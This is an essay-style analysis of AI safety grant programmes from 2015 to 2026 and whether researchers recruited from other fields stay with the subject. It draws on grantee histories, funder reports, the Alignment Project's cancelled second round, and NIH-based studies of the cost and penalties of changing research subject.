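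The midtraining paper shows how much easier it is for machine learning researchers to reach a safety audience. Its references include posts on the same technique from the alignment blogs of OpenAI (March 2026) and Anthropic (May 2026). The paper contributed to a discussion developers were already having, about a technique they could change in their next training run. An economist's theorem has no obvious use in a training run until someone turns it into an experiment, and the grant may not pay for that person. Citation counts over the first year or two will therefore tend to favour machine learning projects, whatever the value of the others.

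The shortest Alignment Project grants should have ended by October 2026, unless they started late. If UK AISI published the grantees' final reports, readers could compare the outsiders' proposals with their results without waiting for journal articles.

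## Whether grantees stayed with the subject

Most of the 2025 and 2026 grants are still running or have only just ended, so it is too early to tell whether their recipients will stay with AI safety. Grantees from two earlier calls have had longer to decide. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call reached law, economics and philosophy as well as computer science. Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards went mostly to people already in machine learning, so they are a useful comparison. Neither funder seems to have published how many grantees still work on the subject.

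### How to trace a grantee

A grantee stays engaged if she goes on publishing, supervising or seeking funding on AI safety after her first grant ends. Publications are the easiest of these to check, but her later papers have to be compared with her earlier ones. Suppose a legal scholar wrote ten papers in the five years before her grant, none of them on AI, and ten in the five years after it ended, three of them on liability for AI systems. She has moved partway into the subject. A colleague who wrote ten papers in each period, six of them on AI, has also stayed with the subject, but the grant cannot have brought him to it. Counting only the later papers would rank him above her.

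Whether grantees stayed with the subject should be measured from the end of their funding. Most of the 2015 projects began around September of that year and could last three years, so a grantee's paper from 2020 may well be the last product of the grant. Checking ten years after a grant began is therefore a better test than checking after five.

The result also depends on which papers count. The Future of Life Institute paid for work on tax policy and on military robots, and few current reviewers of alignment proposals would call either alignment. A fair study of grantees' later work would report two results, one using the scope of the original call and one using a narrower definition.

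Publication records don't capture people who move into companies and publish less, or people who decide their results are too dangerous to publish. They also don't show who would have stayed with the subject without the money. As with the Alignment Project, the best evidence on that would be the applicants who narrowly lost. The Future of Life Institute invited about 75 applicants to send full proposals in 2015 and funded 37. The roughly 38 near misses have a decade of later papers to examine, but only the institute and its reviewers know all their names.

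### The 2015 call

Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the winners. About 12% of applications succeeded, compared with just under 8% at the Alignment Project. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put planned funding at about $7 million over three years, from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. He listed law, policy and economics alongside computer science. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a later figure of $6.5 million.

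The philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford was to get $1.5 million, over a fifth of the planned total. Four smaller grants paid for conferences and teaching. That left an average of about $158,000 for each of the other 32 projects, to last up to three years.

The institute did not break down its grantees by field and named few of their departments, but at least seven lead researchers came from outside computer science. The table compares what they had written about AI before 2015 with what they did later. It uses only each person's best-known work, so it can show that someone stayed with the subject but not that anyone left.

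| Grantee | Field | 2015 project | Before the grant | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy | Research centre on AI strategy | *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of advanced AI (2014) | *Deep Utopia*, a book on life after advanced AI (2024) |
| Wendell Wallach | Ethics | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | *Moral Machines*, a book written with Colin Allen (2009) | Co-led an initiative on AI and equality at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute |
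| Peter Asaro | Philosophy of technology | Legal liability for harm done by autonomous systems | Article on banning autonomous weapons (2012) | Book chapter on autonomous weapons (2020) |
| Heather Roff | Political science | Human control of AI-driven weapons | Article on autonomous weapons (2014) | Article on trust in autonomous weapons, with David Danks (2018) |
| Seth Baum | Risk analysis | Model of the routes to superintelligence | Survey of experts on human-level AI, with colleagues (2011) | Survey of projects to build general AI, with colleagues (2020) |
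| Michael Webb | Economics | Tax policy during a move to full automation | Early in his career | Working paper on AI and jobs (2019) |
| Seth Herd | Neuroscience | Safety of AI modelled on the brain | Models of how the brain makes decisions | Full-time work on alignment after 2022 |

Five of the seven had already written about the risks or ethics of AI, although they were outsiders to computer science. The fact that most of them kept working on the subject is therefore weak evidence that the call was effective. Roff's later article came out while the 2015 projects could still have been running, so it does not show that she continued after the grant.

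Webb kept working on AI, but on how it affects jobs, which was close to his original project. He therefore stayed with the subject as the 2015 call defined it, though neither his original project nor his later work would count under a definition limited to alignment.

Whether Herd counts as having stayed with the subject depends on when one checks. He worked in computational neuroscience until the end of 2022, so a check at five years would probably have recorded him as having taken a grant and gone back to his old field. At ten years he was working on alignment full time. He has written in his profile on the forum LessWrong that worry about how others might use his research had made him reluctant to publish his best ideas. Anyone tracing him through publications would have mistaken that reluctance for loss of interest.

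The table omits some outsiders because a computer scientist led their project. Vincent Conitzer's team planned to combine computer science, philosophy and psychology to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements. In 2024 he published a book on the subject, *Moral AI*, with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. This nine-year collaboration is better evidence of staying with the subject than most of the entries above, but a count of lead researchers would include only Conitzer.

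Two younger grantees trained in other subjects went furthest. Owain Evans, who has a doctorate in philosophy, proposed inferring people's preferences from their imperfect choices. He now leads a safety research group, and in 2025 he helped show that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Long Ouyang, a psychologist by training, proposed using ideas from linguistics to make programs that understand what a user means. He joined OpenAI and became the first author of the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained on human ratings and a forerunner of ChatGPT.

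Evans and Ouyang had no settled career to go back to, whereas a professor of law or economics does. If that explains the difference, the 2026 winners of the Alignment Project, nearly all of them established, are less likely to change subject than the 2015 cohort was. But two people whose work became famous are limited evidence, since someone who held a similar grant and then became a data analyst would not come to mind.

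### What the funder thought after 18 months

The fullest account of the 2015 cohort by a funder is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. By the time of the update, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one per project, and had organised or attended 87 workshops. The workshop figure is not very informative because it includes events that a grantee only attended.

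A rough sorting of the projects by two members of staff is more useful. They thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the call. Eight had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and the staff thought these people would probably have done something similar anyway. They suspected that at least some of six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead regardless, and doubted that Open Philanthropy would have funded any of them directly.

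Staff had low confidence in these judgements and named almost none of the projects, but the policy group probably included several of the outsiders in the table. If so, the funder thought the call had made the least difference to the people that a study tracing outsiders would follow.

The 2015 call also gives a little evidence on applicants near the cut-off. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line until Open Philanthropy added money. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is a good reason to think that the applicants who just missed out were not much worse than the winners, and so that comparing the two groups would be fair.

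Open Philanthropy came away somewhat more worried about relabelling than before. Relabelling undermines the grant and also makes it hard to trace whether the grantee stayed with the subject. A researcher who never changed subject can keep describing her papers in the call's terms for as long as those terms attract money, and a search for "AI safety" in her titles would count her as having stayed. The tracer has to read each paper to see what question it addresses, which is slow and needs someone who knows the field.

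The grant terms did little to help researchers who wanted to move into AI safety. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy said was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The Future of Life Institute had to issue multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, and some grantees reported that this made it harder to plan work, hire people and get their universities to approve the plans.

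*New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that Katja Grace's small group, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310 from the institute and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The two grants were expected to slightly more than cover a part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace stayed with the subject and later ran some of the best-known surveys of what AI researchers expect, but she had started the group before the grant. A tenured lawyer with the same money would have had a side project for a year, and it would not be surprising if she then dropped it.

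### Researchers already in machine learning

Percy Liang, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, also won a 2015 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600 over four years from 2017 for work by him and three graduate students. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* reproduces the notice of a further $1.5 million over three years. The 2017 grant was about $334,000 a year, more than five times the annual funding of many 2015 projects.

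Liang clearly stayed engaged, but a funder also kept funding him. Any difference between him and Asaro or Webb could therefore reflect the level of support as well as the kind of researcher. A better comparison would be with outsiders who were funded for nine years, but there may be very few of them.

The April 2022 awards went to a larger group. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* names 24 recipients and gives a total of $16,604,737, an average of just under $700,000 each if the list is complete. The list reflects the call's restriction to deep learning, and includes no philosophers, economists or lawyers. David Blei at Columbia and Victor Veitch at Chicago hold posts in statistics, and Surya Ganguli's is in applied physics, but all three publish in machine learning.

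Two of the researchers won grants more than once. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at Michigan who uses methods from economics, won one in 2015 to study whether automated traders could destabilise financial markets, and another in 2022 for measuring and forecasting risks. Ganguli won a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022 for interpretability, and an Alignment Project grant with Eva Silverstein in 2026. UK AISI presented the pair's project as an example of its range, but Open Philanthropy had begun funding Ganguli's alignment work almost four years earlier, so only Silverstein might count as a recruit.

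A tracer study must record where people went as well as whether they left, because some who move into industry keep working on safety. Samuel Bowman, who was at New York University in 2022, went to work on alignment at Anthropic. Chelsea Finn of Stanford co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds AI for robots. A study that looked only for new grant applications might count both as having left the field, which would be wrong for Bowman.

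Even tracing everyone in both groups might not settle whether outsiders leave sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that 18 of the 24 recipients from 2022 (75%) and four of the seven outsiders from 2015 (57%) were still working on safety after five years. With numbers this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The field had also changed a good deal between the two calls, and the 2022 group could expect far more money, jobs and attention for safety work than anyone could in 2015. A pooled study of outsiders across several calls would be more likely to find a real difference, if there is one.

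### Two doctoral students at Princeton

Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $500,000 over four years for research, teaching and course development by two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen. The grant's stated purpose was to help them explore a move from optimisation algorithms to alignment.

Chen has published at least one paper that is a clear step in that direction, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, which she wrote with Hazan and two others. It applies the students' speciality to debate between AI systems, the technique that UK AISI favours.

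The speciality is online learning, in which a program chooses an action again and again and learns after each round how well it did. Its regret is the gap between its own total score and the score it would have had by always playing the best single action:

regret = total score of the best fixed action − total score of the program

If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither could do better by switching strategies. Designers of debate want the AI systems to reach an equilibrium because most of the theoretical arguments for debate concern what happens there.

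The standard algorithms need more computing per round as the number of possible actions grows, and in a debate each action is a whole argument. A system writing 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 arguments to choose from. Chen and her colleagues instead assumed that the player can ask an "oracle", in practice a language model, for a good reply to what the opponent has been doing. With this help, their algorithm runs efficiently, and its regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions. The natural logarithm of 10^470 is only about 1,080. They also ran a few experiments on debates between language models.

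This is a very good example of skill carrying over from another part of the subject, though the two students did not come from far away. Optimisation is part of machine learning or close to it, and both students are better known for work on controlling systems under unpredictable disturbances. A few papers on alignment among many on control would mean that the student explored the move but mostly stayed with control. The grant would still have done what Open Philanthropy wanted, since it paid for exploring. Its effect on the students who took the new courses would not show up in publications.

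### Whether the funders stayed

Researchers who want to stay with the subject need a second grant, which depends on the funder. The Future of Life Institute held another round in 2018, when the first grants were ending, and Evans and Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, won money in both. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which had also helped pay for Grace's work, closed in April 2024. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* links the closure to a controversy involving Bostrom, while the institute's closing statement attributes it to its faculty at Oxford, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Neither explanation involves a loss of interest in the subject among the institute's members.

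The Alignment Project's grantees have already seen the UK government announce a second round for summer 2026 and then go back on it. In March, according to the project's website, applications were still expected to reopen in summer. By August, UK AISI no longer expected to run the round that year. It did not explain the change, and it gave no names or dates for the other academic grant programmes it had in mind.

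Many of the staff had left in the meantime. On 15 June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, were starting a non-profit named Sequent. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the Alignment Project's backers. Sequent soon changed its name to Resolution. According to Resolution, the alignment team had run the Alignment Project, and Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and Jacob Pfau, whom the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris thanked in their paper. Another founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's page about him.

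The departures are the most likely explanation for the cancellation, because it would be hard to run a second round of 800 applications without the people who ran the first. Neither UK AISI nor Resolution has given that as the reason, though, and a lack of money is another possibility. During the first round, Irving wrote that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to support them. Even after new partners joined, around 40 of those proposals were not funded, and applicants who had hoped to reapply in the summer could not.

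Resolution's founders say they made the move mainly because time is short. They think superintelligent AI could arrive within a few years, and that separate groups sharing ideas every six months would have very few exchanges before then. They want theorists and engineers in the same building, with AI systems doing much of the research. They also think one large organisation can raise money more easily than many small ones. They hope to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, roughly three to four times the funding of the whole Alignment Project.

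This is close to the opposite of an open call, which funds people who stay in their own departments and may never meet. Resolution accepts that academics are best placed to tackle some problems, and it may one day pass money on to other groups. But it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits that its recruiting may make experienced researchers scarcer elsewhere. Its founders have younger researchers in mind, but a mid-career statistician who has just won her first safety grant also needs someone to teach her the field. Some of the researchers who were to advise the Alignment Project's grantees may now work for Resolution, and UK AISI has not said who has replaced them.

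Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, came from outside machine learning. He gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a far bigger commitment than any project grant requires. Timaeus could offer him a job in the new field, which a grant of six to 24 months does not. Funders who want more people to make such a move may need to pay for posts.

The UK still has public money for some newcomers. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed funding as open in two of its own programmes, including Safeguarded AI. That programme's grantees include specialists in category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) and in mathematical proofs about software. A mathematician who was turned down by the Alignment Project might get funding there, but the programme has much less to offer an auction theorist.

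## What studies of other sciences show about paying researchers to change subject

AI safety funders do not appear to have published anything about what rejected applicants did next, so nobody can say how much of the grantees' later work the money caused. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, keeps records on rejected as well as successful applicants, and an economist has used them to estimate what it takes to get a scientist to change subject. Other researchers have measured how well scientists do after they switch, and how reviewers score proposals from outside their own field.

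### What it costs to move a biologist

Most scientists who apply to the NIH propose their own subject. The NIH also issues calls, which it names requests for applications (RFAs), and each sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) treats every RFA as a choice for about 140,000 scientists who could have applied. Of the roughly 20 million pairs of a scientist and an RFA, only about one in 1,800 led to an application.

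For each pair he needed to know how far the call was from the scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to match related articles:

similarity of two documents = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in the first × weight in the second)

A topic's weight rises with how often the document uses it and falls with how common it is in other documents. Two papers therefore count as closer if they both discuss the same obscure monkey virus, but hardly any closer if they both discuss cells. Other things equal, a topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the total.

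He then estimated, in effect, this equation:

chance of applying = a × similarity + b × money on offer − c × expected number of rivals + other features of the call and the scientist

Dividing a by b gives the price of distance, which is the extra money needed to keep a scientist equally likely to apply when the topic moves one unit further away. The equation includes a term for rivals because larger sums attract more applicants. Without that term, money would appear about 40% less attractive than it is.

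Getting scientists to change subject was expensive. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019) wrote in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that scientists would have to expect to receive roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

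One standard deviation is a small change of subject. The paper's appendix gives two examples, each starting from a real publication and describing a possible next project by the same scientist.

| | Latest project | Closer than the average next project | Average next project | Further than the average next project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine researcher | Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys | Dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys | DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, in rhesus monkeys | New method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |
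| Economist | Scale and scope in drug discovery | Advantages of size in drug research | Experience and alliances in drug research | Effects of Medicare on drug research |

The three possible next projects are one standard deviation apart. By Myers's estimate, the vaccine researcher would be equally willing to take the dengue project with ordinary funding or the immunodeficiency project with four times as much, though both test a vaccine in the same animal. The economist's projects all concern the pharmaceutical industry. A move from drug research to language models would be a much larger change than any in this table, and we can't tell from the data how much funding it would take.

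### How firm the estimate is

Sampling error is a minor problem with so many observations. The standard error is about 4% of the estimate for similarity and 12% of the estimate for money. How similarity is measured matters more. When Myers changed which publications he compared with the call and how he combined their scores, one standard deviation of similarity was equivalent to between about three and nearly six standard deviations of money.

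*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), an account of the working paper, also gives a much lower price, an award about 65% larger than the scientist would have received for staying in the same subject. This estimate probably comes from a second method, in which Myers compared expected awards in targeted and open competitions. Unless the two estimates are for moves of different sizes, the gap between 65% and fourfold is a better guide to the uncertainty than the standard errors.

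The topics themselves may also have raised the amount of money needed to get scientists to switch. NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those areas because they found them dull or hopeless, part of the money compensated them for that and not for moving far from their earlier work. The topic could have the opposite effect in AI safety, because AI is fashionable and some people would like an excuse to work on it.

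### Who answers a call, and for how long

Calls for proposals overwhelmingly attract researchers whose work is already close to the subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call's subject has roughly 100 times as large an effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracts applicants, but the effect is far weaker. The little that is known about the Alignment Project's winners fits this pattern. Several work in other departments but had published on machine learning for years.

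Winning a grant did change what scientists worked on. The NIH reviews proposals in one set of groups and funds them from another set of budgets, so two proposals of equal quality can have different chances of funding. Myers compared winners and losers in this position. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Dinerstein puts the gain in the working paper at 16% to 24% more publications, with no improvement in the standing of the journals. The published version, however, suggests that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

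Both effects faded after four to five years. A typical RFA grant lasts four years, according to Dinerstein, so scientists seem to have returned to their old subjects at about the time the money ran out. An AI safety funder that checks on its grantees a year after the award would see the change at its strongest. Alignment Project grants last two years at most, so if the same pattern holds, many grantees would return to their earlier work by about 2028.

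Myers found it surprising that almost no major science funder pays for the adjustment to a new subject. He knew of no grant meant only to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus. AI safety funders mostly don't pay for this either, and UK AISI's grants exclude training. Open Philanthropy's $500,000 for two Princeton doctoral students to explore a move into alignment is an exception, but the students had little to give up by switching.

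### What happens to the work of people who move

A scientist who accepts the money may still do worse work in the new subject. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured this across millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals that the same author had cited over the previous few years:

distance = 1 − (old references · new references) / (length of old × length of new)

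The dot means multiplying the two lists journal by journal and adding the results. The distance is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if the lists have no journals in common.

A hypothetical statistician has only ever cited one statistics journal. If half the references in her next paper are to that journal and half are to a machine learning conference, the distance is 0.29. If only a fifth are to the journal and the rest are to the conference, it is 0.76.

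The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely their papers were to be among the 5% most cited in their field and year. About 7% of the papers closest to the author's earlier work were that highly cited, compared with about 2% of the most distant. Hill and colleagues found this penalty in nearly every field they examined, and it has grown over five decades. It persists for senior and junior researchers and for work with grant funding. It also persists for teams, so Schmidt Sciences' preference for collaborations may help outsiders less than one would hope. Distant moves were also less likely to end in a published paper.

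The lower impact of researchers who change subject may have causes other than the move itself. People whose work is going badly have more reason to leave a subject, and people who have just had a success have good reason to continue with it. Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by studying researchers who had built on a paper that its journal later retracted. These researchers had to change direction through no fault of their own, and their work also had less impact. But they had also lost part of the foundation of their work, which could lower their impact whatever subject they moved to.

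The COVID-19 pandemic provided another test because it drew in scientists from many fields at once. Papers on the virus attracted so many citations that researchers could still benefit from moving to the subject, but papers by those who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse than other papers on the virus. For AI safety, this suggests that a surge of interest in a field can hide the penalty for changing subject without removing it.

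Citations also depend on whether an author already has readers in the field. A physicist who writes her first paper on language models has no readers in that field yet, and people in her old field have no reason to cite it. A funder cares more about her fifth paper, and a citation figure that covers all moves to distant fields does not show how quickly newcomers catch up.

In some studies, changing subject seems to harm senior researchers less. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, researchers who became more specialised by one standard deviation received about 25% more citations per paper. This gain shrank with experience but never turned negative. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others during roughly the first 12 years of their careers and more than others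 after that. This is also a correlation, and successful professors may switch because their success makes it less risky. If so, the established professors who won Alignment Project grants are the people best able to withstand any harm from switching, whether or not they have much reason to switch.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) offers a partial counterexample from machine learning. It follows researchers in the field through the rise of deep learning after 2013. Those who kept to their earlier directions published more papers, but the papers had less impact, and the gap widened gradually over the decade. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because the field itself moved away from the researchers who didn't change direction. The study concerns people who were already in machine learning, but it gives a statistician some reason to think that learning about language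 models is worthwhile even if it leads to a few poor papers.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar proposals

A newcomer first needs a reviewer to approve her plan. *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a leading research university, in which 142 reviewers were randomly assigned to 15 proposals, producing 2,130 scores. Random assignment matters because reviewers normally receive or choose proposals close to their own work, so researchers cannot separate the effect of a reviewer's expertise from that of the proposal's quality.

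Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues thought the more likely reasons were that experts notice more faults in work they understand, and that all reviewers struggle to judge ideas far from what is already known. They also considered whether specialists were holding down their rivals, but concluded that the pattern did not fit that explanation.

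The finding about closeness is stronger than the one about novelty. Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, so differences between close and distant reviewers' scores for the same proposal must come from the reviewers. Novelty is a property of the proposal, and there were only 15 proposals. A very novel proposal may also be vague or badly planned, and randomising the reviewers cannot rule out that this affected its scores.

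For an outsider, the two effects work against each other. Suppose an auction theorist proposes to study AI systems that bid against one another. A machine learning specialist who knows little auction theory might judge the mathematics generously but may find the idea strange. An economist will recognise the idea but also see the weak assumptions in the model. Outsiders might well ask for a reviewer from their own field, but that could lower their score.

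Differences in how harshly reviewers mark can put applicants from one field at a disadvantage, depending on how the funder combines scores. If economists mark the economics proposals and machine learning researchers mark the rest, every economist who applies is at a disadvantage when the economists mark more harshly. A funder could avoid most of this problem by giving each proposal one reviewer from each field and comparing each score only with the same reviewer's other scores.

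Open Philanthropy had the opposite worry about its 2025 call, that its staff would decline good work on unfamiliar topics because they could not recognise it. The experiment's finding and this worry may both be right, because the reviewers in the experiment had to score everything they received, whereas a busy grantmaker can drop a puzzling proposal without scoring it.

A contact in the new field may help. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applications to PhD programmes and finds that applicants changing discipline did worse than comparable applicants who did not. The penalty was 0.035 per unit of distance for those with no recommender in the new field and about 0.009 for those with one. The difference of 0.026 has a standard error of 0.017, so it could be chance. Applicants who can find such a recommender may also be better prepared. Still, this comparison is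 the closest thing to a measurement of what a newcomer might gain from one of the Alignment Project's research sponsors.

### Whether the figures carry over to AI safety

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, far more than Myers's prices would predict if taken at face value. With an average grant of perhaps £450,000 and a success rate of 7.5%, the expected value of applying was about £34,000. If a modest shift in subject costs millions, nobody would make one for that amount.

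Part of the explanation is that the first stage required only a short form, which commits nobody to changing anything and so attracts people who would turn down the full offer. Another part is that biomedical laboratories are expensive to run. The fourfold figure probably applies better to other fields than the dollar figure does, because it is relative to the grants a scientist is used to. An economic theorist whose previous grants were about £100,000 would get more than four times as much from an award of £450,000.

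Equipment accounts for some of the difference in cost. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000; a mathematician who turns to alignment needs no such equipment. But he also lists obstacles that theorists share with everyone else: specialised knowledge that goes to waste, a liking for one's own subject, and the influence of colleagues. Colleagues may influence an economist just as strongly, since her department will probably judge her for promotion on her publications in economics journals.

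It is harder to say whether newcomers benefit from AI safety being a young field. They have fewer results to catch up on, but much of what AI safety researchers know is in blog posts and conversations, which are difficult to find from outside. COVID-19 research was also new, and the researchers who came to it from the most distant fields still did worse.

Measures of distance also work poorly for researchers who bring an old method to a new subject. Bergemann and Morris kept their tools but replaced the human employee with an AI system. An algorithm that counts shared topics would record a large distance, though much of their expertise carried over. Relabelling would cause the opposite mistake. Software can also misinterpret another discipline's vocabulary. When Myers ran his own abstract through the National Library of Medicine's automatic indexer, it treated "elasticity" as the way a stretched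 material springs back.

His data end in 2009, long before anyone could ask a chatbot to explain a paper or write code, and this may be the largest difference. AI tools have probably made practical skills easier to acquire. A statistician who has never trained a neural network can now get an experiment working much sooner than she could have ten years ago, and she can ask elementary questions without embarrassment. The tools help much less with knowing which questions matter, or whether somebody has already tried an idea and dropped it. Insiders can use them too, so an outsider could become more capable and remain just as far behind.

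The wider evidence is not encouraging. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on caution in science, describes a study of 41 million papers that James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. Researchers who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI use favoured established fields over new ideas, possibly because AI works best where there is already plenty of data and literature. The study doesn't show whether AI has made it easier for scientists to change subject, and the researchers who took up AI may already have been more productive.

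Someone could test this more directly by repeating Myers's analysis on NIH RFAs from just before and just after capable chatbots appeared, to see whether scientists now apply to calls further from their own research for the same money. Chatbots also make it easy to write an application in the language of a call, which could distort a measure of distance based on applications. Comparing the call with the papers that scientists published before applying, as Myers did, would avoid most of that problem.
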